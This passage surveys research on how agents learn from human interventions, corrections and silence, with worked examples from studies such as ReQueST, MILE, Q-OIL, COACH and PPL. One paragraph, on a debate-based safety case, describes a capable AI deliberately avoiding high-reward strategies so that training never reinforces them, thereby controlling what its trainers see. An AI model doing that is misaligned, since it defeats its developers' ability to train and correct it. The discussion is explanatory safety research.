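Twenty contractors explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to stay safe. Their 15,000 recordings were used to train the simulator. One contractor then watched 500 clips of random behaviour and drew a curve for each that showed how well the agent was doing at every moment. The software used these curves to compose another 200 clips, half with high predicted reward and half with low, and the contractor rated those too. The ratings took 10 hours in total, compared with 160 for the recordings.

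| Agent | Apples collected | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 of 3 | 3 to 20 times fewer during training than standard reinforcement learning |
| Standard reinforcement learning, given the true rewards | 3 of 3 | More than 900 before it learned to stay on |
| Random actions | 1 of 3 | In about half of the episodes |

All of ReQueST's falls during training were mistakes that contractors made while recording. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of falls and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe. It could learn to avoid the edge from clips recorded near it, without any examples of falls.

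The researchers helped the agent by writing a rule that gave it a bonus whenever an apple it was approaching suddenly disappeared. Simpler feedback worked much worse. With only the labels good, neutral and unsafe, the agent ate barely one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed it eating one. Random queries can therefore miss successes as well as dangers.

Rahtz and colleagues also describe a case the method may not handle. If a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the moment it falls, so there are no nearly unsafe states to learn from. Practising with plastic cups might help. The method also assumes that people can recognize danger.

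ReQueST makes people wait while the software composes each new set of clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a few minutes of play. A user drives a car in the learned simulator and can leave the road or hit another car on purpose. The software then cuts the recordings into clips, and the user compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice.

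An ordinary preference might count as 0.75 and a preference for safety reasons as 1. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 0.75 corresponds to a difference in total reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, while training on a value of 1 keeps pushing the two totals further apart. In tests with real users, this method needed much less computing time than other ways of producing clips, and sometimes led to better driving. Giving safety reasons made the car safer in the respects that users cared about, but sometimes worsened its performance or made it less safe in other ways.

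With this method, coverage depends on what the user thinks to try. All these methods also depend on what the recordings contain. If no recording includes a staircase, the simulator is unlikely to generate one.

### When the agent can afford to learn from mistakes

Simulators and random queries take effort, and some mistakes do so little harm that they can be fixed afterwards. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, argues that fixing mistakes afterwards is acceptable in *low-stakes* situations, where no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. The system can then make mistakes in unfamiliar states, because retraining will change its behaviour before the damage adds up.

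Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system chooses $y$ at time $t$ and behaves ideally from then on. If $y_t$ is its actual choice and $y_t^*$ the ideal one, the total loss over $T$ decisions is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big)$$

No single term can exceed $\rho$, the largest difference one decision can make. Let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The goal is to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions within a constant multiple of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. If $\rho$, $k$ and the constant are all 1, this allows a loss of 10 over 100 decisions and 100 over 10,000, so the allowed average loss per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

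The guarantee is only useful if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. If a robot dirties the rug until its owner retrains it in the evening, the result is a cleaning bill. If it pushes a heavy box down the stairs onto somebody, $\rho$ is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The owner can reduce $k$ by retraining more often, but even immediate retraining comes after the first accident.

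Christiano acknowledges that the proof does not cover neural networks, although he expects something similar to hold for them. The proof also assumes that the system trains on an accurate measure of value. Disaster is still possible when stakes are low, because things can get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand. Corrections would not prevent this, since observers cannot interrupt harm they do not recognize.

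The self-sustaining errors described above are a reason to doubt a later reviewer's argument that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. Suppose a robot wrongly avoids a harmless 12-move route and always takes a 16-move route instead. It loses 4 points on every delivery, or 4,000 over 1,000 deliveries. Each mistake is trivial, but the total loss grows in proportion to $T$, not its square root. Christiano's definition assumes that the system sometimes acts at random, which would eventually expose the error, but a robot that learns only from its owner's interruptions may never act at random.

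*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes condition to an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a report, and then the developers reset the data centre. Training continues throughout, with rewards based on debates between AI systems, not on human interruptions. Each of these precautions limits the harm a few bad actions can do.

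Buhl and colleagues' argument for continued training also needs evidence that the system has not avoided strategies that would have earned high rewards. A capable system might avoid them deliberately so that training doesn't reinforce them, and it would then be choosing which behaviours its trainers see. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably, and that their argument fails where a few errors could cause great harm.

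*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) had already described a model of learning for such cases, in which certain failures must never happen. It suggests, among other things, using a red team to look for situations in which the system would fail, although Christiano doubted that this could work on its own.

The agent can also ask before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why an agent needs help. The agent must choose between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which without trying one. The agent in the paper asks a mentor what to do whenever a state is too unlike those it already knows about. This approach assumes that what the agent has learned in one state also holds approximately in similar ones.

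Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. But the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on total loss over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the bound on average loss per step then takes 64 times as many steps when $n$ is 2 and about 4 million times as many when $n$ is 10, compared with four times as many under Christiano's low-stakes bound.

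## When people step in, and what silence means

The agent's route determines which states a person sees, and the person decides which of those to correct. Suppose the box-pushing robot clips the edge of the rug ten times and its owner stops it twice. The other eight times, the owner may have been looking away or thought the damage too slight to get up for. Under the rule that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, those eight passes still become training data, each labeled as an acceptable action.

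### How often silence hides a mistake

Let $b$ be the share of the agent's actions that are bad, $h$ the share of bad actions that the person stops, and $f$ the share of good actions that the person stops by mistake. The probability that a silent step was bad is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 10% of a robot's actions are bad, and the person catches 70% of those and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. In 1,000 steps, 30 of the 100 bad actions get through, along with 882 of the 900 good ones. So 30 of the 912 steps where the person doesn't step in, or 3.3%, are bad. The other rows show what happens when the person's attention falls or the robot improves.

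| Situation | Bad actions | Bad actions caught | Interventions per 1,000 steps | Interventions that were justified | Silent steps that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive observer | 10% | 70% | 88 | 80% | 3.3% |
| Distracted observer | 10% | 30% | 48 | 63% | 7.4% |
| Nobody watching | 10% | 0% | 0 | – | 10% |
| Attentive observer, better robot | 1% | 70% | 27 | 26% | 0.3% |

When the observer gets distracted, the number of interventions falls by almost half, which looks like an improvement in the robot. Somebody would have to review a sample of the silent steps to tell the difference. When the robot really does improve, silence becomes a more reliable sign that an action was good. But interventions become less reliable, and about three in four are mistakes with the better robot, because there are so few bad actions left to stop. This is a problem for any method that labels a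 state as bad after a single intervention.

The calculation treats every miss as random. If that were true, watching longer would fix the problem, since the chance of missing the same fault five times in a row would be only $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. But an owner who doesn't know that dragging a box damages wool will be silent every time, and the agent will become increasingly certain that the rug is safe.

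### Tolerance, delay and distraction

People let some flaws pass on purpose, as the lenient oracle did in the blind-spot experiments. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model this tolerance as a limit on errors that build up over time. If $c^*(s,a)$ is the cost that the person privately assigns to an action, they step in when the total over the last $w$ steps and the current one exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

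$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose a car drifts out of its lane at a cost of 0.2 per step. An observer with a threshold of 1 steps in at the sixth step, and one with a threshold of 3 waits until the sixteenth. If the drift costs only 0.08 per step and $w$ is 30, the total never exceeds 2.5, so the second observer never steps in.

Zhu and colleagues also had people supervise simulated cars, and found that delays arose without prompting. Sometimes the observers "simply did not react in time". At other times they saw the mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover, and in some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash.

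The agent learns less from late corrections. If a robot veers off its path and the person grabs the controls just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert and the same amount of correction data for each delay. They used HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to copy what the expert does after taking over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

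Delay also makes silence misleading, because the steps before a late intervention include mistakes that nobody stopped. An older method called EIL treats steps well before an intervention as good. On a simulated motorway, cars trained this way drove faster than any others in the comparison, and every run ended in a crash or another failure, such as leaving the road. In Zhu and colleagues' own method, the expert rates afterwards how late each intervention was, on a scale of one to four. Its failure rate was 34%, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. But on a roundabout EIL failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger, so counting silence as approval is not always harmful.

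Even a person paying full attention needs time to react. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the feedback arrived between 6 and 24 decisions late. They therefore assigned each signal to an action from several steps earlier.

Shifting the labels by a fixed amount works only if the delay is fairly constant. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of how people react to robot errors outside the laboratory, the average reaction time was 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6. People eventually reacted to almost every error. After repeated errors, they physically helped the robot in 69% of interactions, but in 46% they disengaged, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. These percentages match 9 and 6 out of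 13, so the sample was probably small. They still suggest that people can stop paying attention when the robot is performing worst, which is when their silence is most misleading.

### What people expect of the robot

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people who trusted a robot more watched it more closely and missed fewer of its mistakes. They had expected the opposite. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm when they thought it was going wrong. The robot's planned movements would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% for the others.

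| Robot | Failures that people did not correct | Successes that people corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 25% of the time | 11.3% | 2.0% |
| Succeeds 75% of the time | 2.8% | 9.8% |

People also corrected the better robot earlier. When the arm took a direct route, they stepped in with about 14% of its path left, compared with 5% for the weaker robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the better robot and corrected it at the first sign of trouble, but gave the weaker one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness seems a less likely explanation. The weaker robot did need more corrections (48 per person, compared with 16), but participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what tiredness should cause.

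These rates strongly affect how far silence can be trusted as a sign of success. In 100 placements by the weaker robot, about 33 trials would be silent, and about 8 of those, or a quarter, would be failures. For the better robot, about 1% of silent trials would be failures. Wang and colleagues advise trusting silence less when the robot is competent, but the figures they base this on are inconsistent with the rates in the table.

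Familiarity with a robot may affect when people step in differently from how the robot's success rate does. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a robot exploring tunnels and could step in once per recording. Novices stepped in earliest, usually because of something visible, such as the robot stopping near a wall. People with more experience gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. So a novice who stays silent may see nothing wrong, while an expert may have noticed a problem but think the robot could still recover. Only five participants were experienced, so the results for that group are less certain.

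Effort also matters, though there is less direct evidence about how it affects the decision to step in. In the shape-placing study, people who pushed the arm harder tended to place the shape more precisely, but the relationship was weak. A low-effort correction may therefore leave the robot only roughly where the person wanted it.

### MILE: a model of the decision to intervene

If people weigh several things before they step in, a learning method could model that decision and use it to interpret both interventions and silence. *MILE* (Model-based Intervention Learning) takes this approach (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025). USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, explains the work with the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass on a counter. People are likely to stop the arm if they think it will hit the glass, and more likely if the glass is full of water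 than if it is empty.

The model has three parts. The person's own policy, $\pi_h(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that they would choose action $a$ in state $s$. Their *mental model*, $\hat\pi(a' \mid s)$, is what they expect the robot to do. The cost $c$ represents the effort of stepping in. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare their own choice with the one they expect:

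$$P(\text{intervene} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\; \Phi\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s)\big] - c\Big)$$

The expression in square brackets measures how much better the person considers their own action than the robot's. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions exponentially more often, so a difference in log-probability equals a difference in value. The model averages this gap over the robot's expected actions and subtracts the cost. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the result into a probability, which is one half when the average gap equals the cost.

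Suppose the box-pushing robot can go left onto the rug or up past it. The owner would go up 95% of the time.

| What the owner expects | Cost of stepping in | Probability of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The robot will go left with probability 0.9 | 1 | 91% |
| The robot will go left with probability 0.9 | 3 | 35% |
| The robot will go up with probability 0.9 | 1 | 23% |

In the last row, the robot may be about to drive onto the rug, but its owner expects it to go round and will probably stay silent. The formula doesn't include the robot's actual next action, so silence shows only that the improvement the owner expected was too small to justify the effort.

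Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together. One learns the policy that the person would follow, and the other learns the person's mental model of the robot. The training loss gives equal weight to two parts, predicting whether the person steps in and predicting what they do when they take over. Steps where the person stays silent affect only the first part, so the policy does not just copy what the robot did in those steps. After training, the robot uses only the learned policy.

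In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat every competing method after 15 runs with interventions, but the simulated person decided when to step in using MILE's own formula, which gave MILE an advantage. The test on a real robot arm, where a person could take over with a game controller, is better evidence. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing methods barely improved.

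Ten people then supervised the arm, intervening about 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than always guessing that nobody would step in. But it uses only the current state, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see how things develop before stepping in.

### People often react to stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined how much that history matters. Eight people familiar with controlling robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. For comparison, the researchers trained an expert policy for each task and used its value function, $V^*(s)$, to measure how close each state was to success.

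People tended to take over when the robot's recent progress, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, was close to zero or negative, meaning that the robot was stuck or had lost ground over the last $k$ steps. The quality of its latest action was nearly the same whether or not people stepped in. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the link with progress into a simple model in which the person steps in with one probability when progress is below a threshold and another when it is above.

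| How the model predicts interventions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at the rate people intervened | 8% | 8% |
| When the robot's latest action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| When recent progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

The progress model outperformed the others on unseen data, but more than four out of five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. Stalled progress therefore only partly explains when people step in. The model was more useful for choosing between learning methods. It ranked six of them in the same order as tests with four real people did, although the success rates could still differ.

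The study also tested the quality of people's corrections. Depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, and the lowest rate is barely better than chance. About 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from success. This is a serious problem for methods that treat a person's alternative as the right answer, as Saisubramanian and colleagues did when they gave it a penalty of 0. Some of these corrections may have been better than they looked, because a person will seem to lose ground if they reach for a different side of an object than the expert policy would.

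Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, uses corrections as hints about what to try. It gives a small bonus to each step under human control and keeps two estimates of future reward. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, while the other uses only the task reward and provides the value of the next step onwards. This stops the bonus from spreading to earlier steps. If there were only one estimate, a bonus of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 would add 0.45 to the value of the step just before a takeover. The robot would learn to value the situations in which it had got stuck.

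On two tasks with a pair of real robot arms, Q-OIL improved a policy that others had already trained on large amounts of data. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the strongest competing method, and poured coffee beans successfully in 70%, compared with 30%. People also had to control the robot for a smaller share of training. The pouring test had only ten attempts per method.

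### What the moment of intervention can teach

A robot that can detect when a person would step in can correct itself at those moments. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for this from only eight to ten corrected runs per task. When trained on the five states just before each correction, the detector fired in all 10 autonomous runs. It fired in none of the 10 when trained on states from during the corrections. The person has already changed those states, so a robot on its own may never reach them.

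A detector can fire during a run but at the wrong time. In a marker-insertion task, the second detector found 17 of 36 new moments when a person had started a correction. Singh and colleagues add that different operators step in at different times, so a detector trained on one person may not suit another.

The detector switched on small adjustments to the robot's movements, and the robot refined these adjustments by trial and error. Across three tasks, the success rate rose from 33% to 75%. When the robot instead learned to imitate the person's adjustments, it succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, compared with 12 without any adjustment. This supports the finding from Q-OIL that people can reveal where an agent needs help without showing the best way to provide it.

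Timing can also help a robot work out where a person wants it to go. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the same kind of shape-placing task. Their method combines the moment $t_c$ at which the correction began with the position and direction of the person's initial push, $m$. For each possible goal $g$, given the robot's planned path $\xi$, it calculates

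$$P(g \mid t_c, m, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)^{0.8}\; P(m \mid g)^{0.2}$$

Suppose the push points equally towards a red hole and a blue one, but people would be three times as likely to step in at that moment if the red hole were the goal. The probability of red is then $3^{0.8}/(3^{0.8}+1)$, or 71%.

Timing improved these early guesses for corrections that began before the robot had completed 90% of its path. It made them worse when the researchers included corrections from the very end, and it didn't help once the robot had observed where the person let go. The early corrections for which timing was useful were a minority, and only 6.5% of all corrections came in the first 70% of the path. The model also predicted when people would step in more accurately when it considered several features of the robot's motion over time instead of only how efficient its path was.

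### When the same action earns praise and then blame

People's judgements can also depend on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. The workers rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two runs, but in the third it always took the same acceptable but slow route.

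People who had seen bad behaviour rated the first step of that third run 9.8 on average, while those who had seen acceptable behaviour rated it −18.3 and those who had seen good behaviour rated it −10.8. A learner that took these ratings at face value would get contradictory labels for the same action, even though each trainer had a sensible reason for their rating.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action by its *advantage*, which is how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

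$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total from following $\pi$ throughout. In the rug example, suppose each unit of harm reduces the reward as much as one move does. Driving straight over the rug is worth −42, cutting the corner −24 and going round −16. If the robot always drives over the rug, cutting the corner has an advantage of 18 and earns praise, but once the robot has learned to go round, cutting the corner has an advantage of −8 and earns a scolding.

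Silence can therefore also mean that the robot is behaving as usual, whether well or badly. As the robot adopts the route around the rug, the advantage of that route falls to zero, so the owner stops praising it. A bad habit also has zero advantage, because the robot is doing no worse than usual. Real trainers don't seem to follow the formula that closely. The people who had already seen acceptable behaviour twice should have rated the third run near zero, but they punished it.

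MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH around this idea. Praise makes the agent's recent actions more likely, criticism makes them less likely, and silence changes nothing. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's approval, tended to lose behaviours it had already learned. In one test, many quick rewards taught the robot to stay still near a ball. A later single reward for staying still was lower than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction fell and the robot drove off. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour.

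Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can still learn the wrong policy when later rewards should count for less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 8 ten steps away is worth only 2.8 now, so an immediate reward of 5 is better. COACH ignores the discount, so it would favour the 8. Their version, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback from later steps. They proved that it converges whether trainers signal immediate reward, agreement with a target policy, or advantage. The proofs assume that the trainer gives the chosen kind of feedback consistently, which is hard for someone who reacts late, looks away or expects more as the robot improves.

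## Corrections compared with preference comparisons

When an owner pushes a robot arm off its course, the robot can compare the movement it planned with the one the owner imposed. If the owner acted sensibly, the imposed movement is better. The correction is then the same kind of judgement as picking the better of two video clips, so a robot can learn from it with the methods built for preference comparisons. This assumes only that the correction improved on the plan, which is a weaker assumption than that the correction was right, because a clumsy push can still improve on a bad plan.

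### Turning a push into a new reward

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, describe a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. Someone who worries that the mug will break if it falls pushes the arm down. A conventional robot yields to the push but returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Their robot treats the push as evidence about what the person wants and replans the rest of the movement.

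The robot describes a path $\xi$ by the totals of certain features along it, $\Phi(\xi)$, and scores the path by multiplying each total by a weight and adding up the results. The push happens at one moment, so the method first bends the rest of the planned path $\xi_R$ smoothly in the same direction. This gives $\xi_H$, the path the person presumably had in mind. The weights $\theta$ then change by

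$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the features are the mug's height above the table and its distance from a laptop, each measured in metres and added up over ten points on the path.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Difference | Old weight | New weight, with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
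| Height above the table | 5.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Distance from the laptop | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the old weights, the planned path scores 3.0 and the corrected one 2.8. With the new weights, they score −2.3 and −0.48, so the robot now prefers the corrected path. But it also puts slightly less weight on avoiding the laptop, because the person's hand drifted towards it. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a push may tell the robot about only some of the features, and that the robot would have to work out which.

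Under the Bradley-Terry model, the update raises the predicted probability that the person prefers the corrected path from 45% to 86%. Fitting that model to the same pair of paths would move the weights in the same direction, but the steps would shrink as the predicted probability of the person's choice rose. Relative to the step in the table, the first step would be 0.55 times as large, and a second step for an identical push would be 0.29 times as large. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule takes a full step every time, so someone who keeps pushing can move the weights too far.

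Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a real robot arm. They had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry the cup close to the table, or keep it away from a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they pushed with less force and for less time than when it returned to its original plan, and the robot did the tasks better. They rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other, but did not find it easier to predict. The test favoured the method because the researchers told participants which behaviour to aim for and gave the robot the only two features that mattered in each task.

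The forerunner of this rule is *coactive learning*, which Ashesh Jain and colleagues developed for robot arms. The person improves the robot's path, for example by moving one point on it, and the robot uses the improved path to do better next time. Bajcsy and colleagues derive almost the same update from a model of how people choose, and apply it while the arm is still moving.

### What else the person could have done

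Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options $C$. If option $c$ leads to a path with reward $r(c)$, the probability that the person chooses $c^*$ is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c^*))}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c))}$$

A high $\beta$ means that the person reliably picks the best option, and a $\beta$ of 0 means that they choose at random. $C$ contains the two clips in a preference comparison, and every push the person could have made in a correction. An intervention yields a comparison even when the person doesn't provide an alternative. For example, someone who switches the robot off has chosen for it to stop where it is rather than finish what it was doing.

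Jeon and colleagues suggest treating each of Jain's improved paths as a comparison with the original path. Comparing the improved path with a wider set of options can reveal more. For example, suppose the arm carries the mug at 50 cm, the person pushes it down to 30 cm, and the robot considers two explanations.

| Height | Reward if lower is always better | Reward if 30 cm is ideal |
|---|---|---|
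| 50 cm, as planned | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm, after the push | 2 | 2 |
| 10 cm | 4 | 0 |

If the robot only compares 30 cm with 50 cm, the person's choice has a probability of 88% under both explanations, so the push doesn't help the robot decide between them. If the robot assumes that the person could also have pushed the mug down to 10 cm, the probability is 79% if 30 cm is ideal and 12% under the other explanation (with $\beta = 1$). A robot that initially considered both explanations equally likely would then be 87% sure that 30 cm is ideal, because the person stopped there.

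But perhaps a pile of books was in the way and the person couldn't push any lower. The robot should then still be undecided, and its 87% confidence comes entirely from a wrong guess about the person's options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this problem with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

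Freedman and colleagues used small simulated worlds to measure the harm from wrong assumptions about a person's available options. A robot learned from demonstrations how much to avoid lava, and the wrong assumptions usually didn't change what it did. The average loss was close to zero when the person's options included the best one. It was 0.23 when the best option was missing and the robot assumed too many options, and 2.06 when the robot also overlooked some options the person did have. In the worst cases, the person had only bad options and picked the least bad, which was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

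They suggest assuming a large set of options to make this reversal less likely. In the mug example, the extra option helps the robot learn faster if 30 cm really is ideal, but misleads it if lower is always better and the books are in the way.

The value of $\beta$ matters just as much. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the robot would assign only a 54% probability to 30 cm being ideal. People's corrections can be unreliable enough to justify a value that low. If the estimates in the Q-OIL study are right, turning each correction into a preference would have produced a wrong label at least 30% of the time.

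The robot also needs features that can represent the person's reason for a correction. If someone pushes the mug away from a laptop and the robot's features cover only height and speed, it will attribute the push to one of those. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a remedy developed by Bobu and colleagues, which is to estimate how much confidence to place in the current model's ability to explain a correction.

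### Pairs from before and after the intervention

Most methods compare the corrected movement with the planned one and ignore what the robot did before the person stepped in. Wang and Fitzgerald built preference pairs from the robot's behaviour both before and after the intervention, using 876 corrections from 120 people in the shape-placing task described earlier. They tried two ways of pairing the behaviour from each period.

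One assumption about the period after the intervention was that the corrected path as a whole was better than the planned one. The alternative was that it was better at each of 30 matched moments. For the period before the intervention, the assumption was either that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person intervened, or that it improved up to some point and then got worse. The data contain ten steps per second, so if a person intervenes after eight seconds, pairing each moment with the next gives almost 80 comparisons. These aren't independent judgements, since the person made only one decision.

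A neural network learned to give the preferred moment or path in each pair a higher value. The researchers used these values in two tests. In the first, software evaluated about 2,500 places where the person might have wanted the shape to go, and favoured those for which the person's behaviour was most consistent with the learned values. In the second, the software predicted how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

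| Assumption behind the pairs | Mismatch with the true goal (KL divergence) | Average error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path is better as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| The corrected path is better at every matched moment | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Behaviour gets steadily worse before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Behaviour improves, then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

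The correction was the best guide to where the person wanted the shape, while the seconds before it best indicated when the person would act. Comparing whole paths loses detail because a correction may improve only part of a movement. Pairing neighbouring moments worked better than pairing every moment with every later one, perhaps because an intervention shows that things were getting worse but doesn't rank all the earlier moments.

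These figures come from the tests the researchers used to choose their settings. In the final comparison, a model that combined the second and third assumptions did about as well as the better of the two on each test, and beat a version of MILE that the researchers adapted to learn values. Most of the models also worked for people whose corrections they had not learned from.

The form of the value function mattered more than the choice of pairs. When Wang and Fitzgerald replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of features, as in the mug example, the mismatch was at least 1.57 for every type of pair. They also adjusted the values during training until the true goals scored highest, so the preferences alone did not produce the results. No robot has yet used the learned values to change its behaviour.

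### Extending one intervention over the next few steps

An early interruption leaves the robot without labels for the states it was heading towards. Ramakrishnan and colleagues extended their labels to those states. PPL, the method in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), does something similar with preferences.

In their main test, software predicts where a simulated car will be over the next second if it keeps repeating its current action, and draws this path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. PPL then assumes that the person's action $a_h$ would also be better than the car's action $a_n$ in each of the next $L$ predicted states $\tilde s_i$, and trains the policy $\pi$ to minimise

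$$-\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \ln \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s_i) - \beta \ln \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This loss falls as the policy becomes more likely to choose the person's action than its own earlier one. A second loss trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the states they drove through.

Suppose the car is drifting right, towards a barrier, and the person steers left. Steering left would probably also help two tenths of a second further into the drift. After a full second, the car might be so close to the barrier that only braking would help, and the label would be wrong. A small $L$ therefore covers too few dangerous states, and a large one produces too many bad labels. Cai and colleagues prove that the policy falls short of the person's by at most an amount proportional to

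$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error left after training, $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how much the assumed preferences differ from what the person would do, and $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the policy visits. Increasing $L$ raises $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ and lowers $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. In the driving tests, the best value of $L$ was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

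With a real person supervising, PPL trained for 10,000 steps in 12 minutes, and the person was in control for 2,900 of those steps. The car then reached its destination in 76% of test drives. With the most successful competing method, it did so in 46%, and the person was needed for 4,900 steps.

Further tests with a program as the expert help to explain this result. The full method succeeded in 81% of drives, compared with 42% without the preferences. Training the policy to copy the expert's action in the predicted states did not help, as it then succeeded in only 36%. The expert's action was often not the right one in those states, but it was better than what the car had been about to do, and learning from a comparison requires only that one action be better than the other.

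Training on preferences without any copying did far worse, at 4%. The car can learn that one action is better than another without learning which action is good, and many ways of avoiding a rejected action also end in a crash. Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation and assumed that the expert always knows the best correction.

### The same corrections, copied or compared

PPL relies on a guess that an action would still help a few steps later. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for real robot arms that avoids this guess. The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's planned movement in the room. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps proposing its next 1.5 seconds of actions, and the software pairs each rejected proposal with what the arm actually did from the same position.

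This let the researchers test directly whether it is better to copy corrections or to treat them as preferences. They recorded five episodes of corrections for each of four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer, then trained policies on the same recordings both ways. The table shows success rates averaged over the four tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

| When the operator stepped in | Policy copies the corrections | Policy learns preferences |
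|---|---|---|
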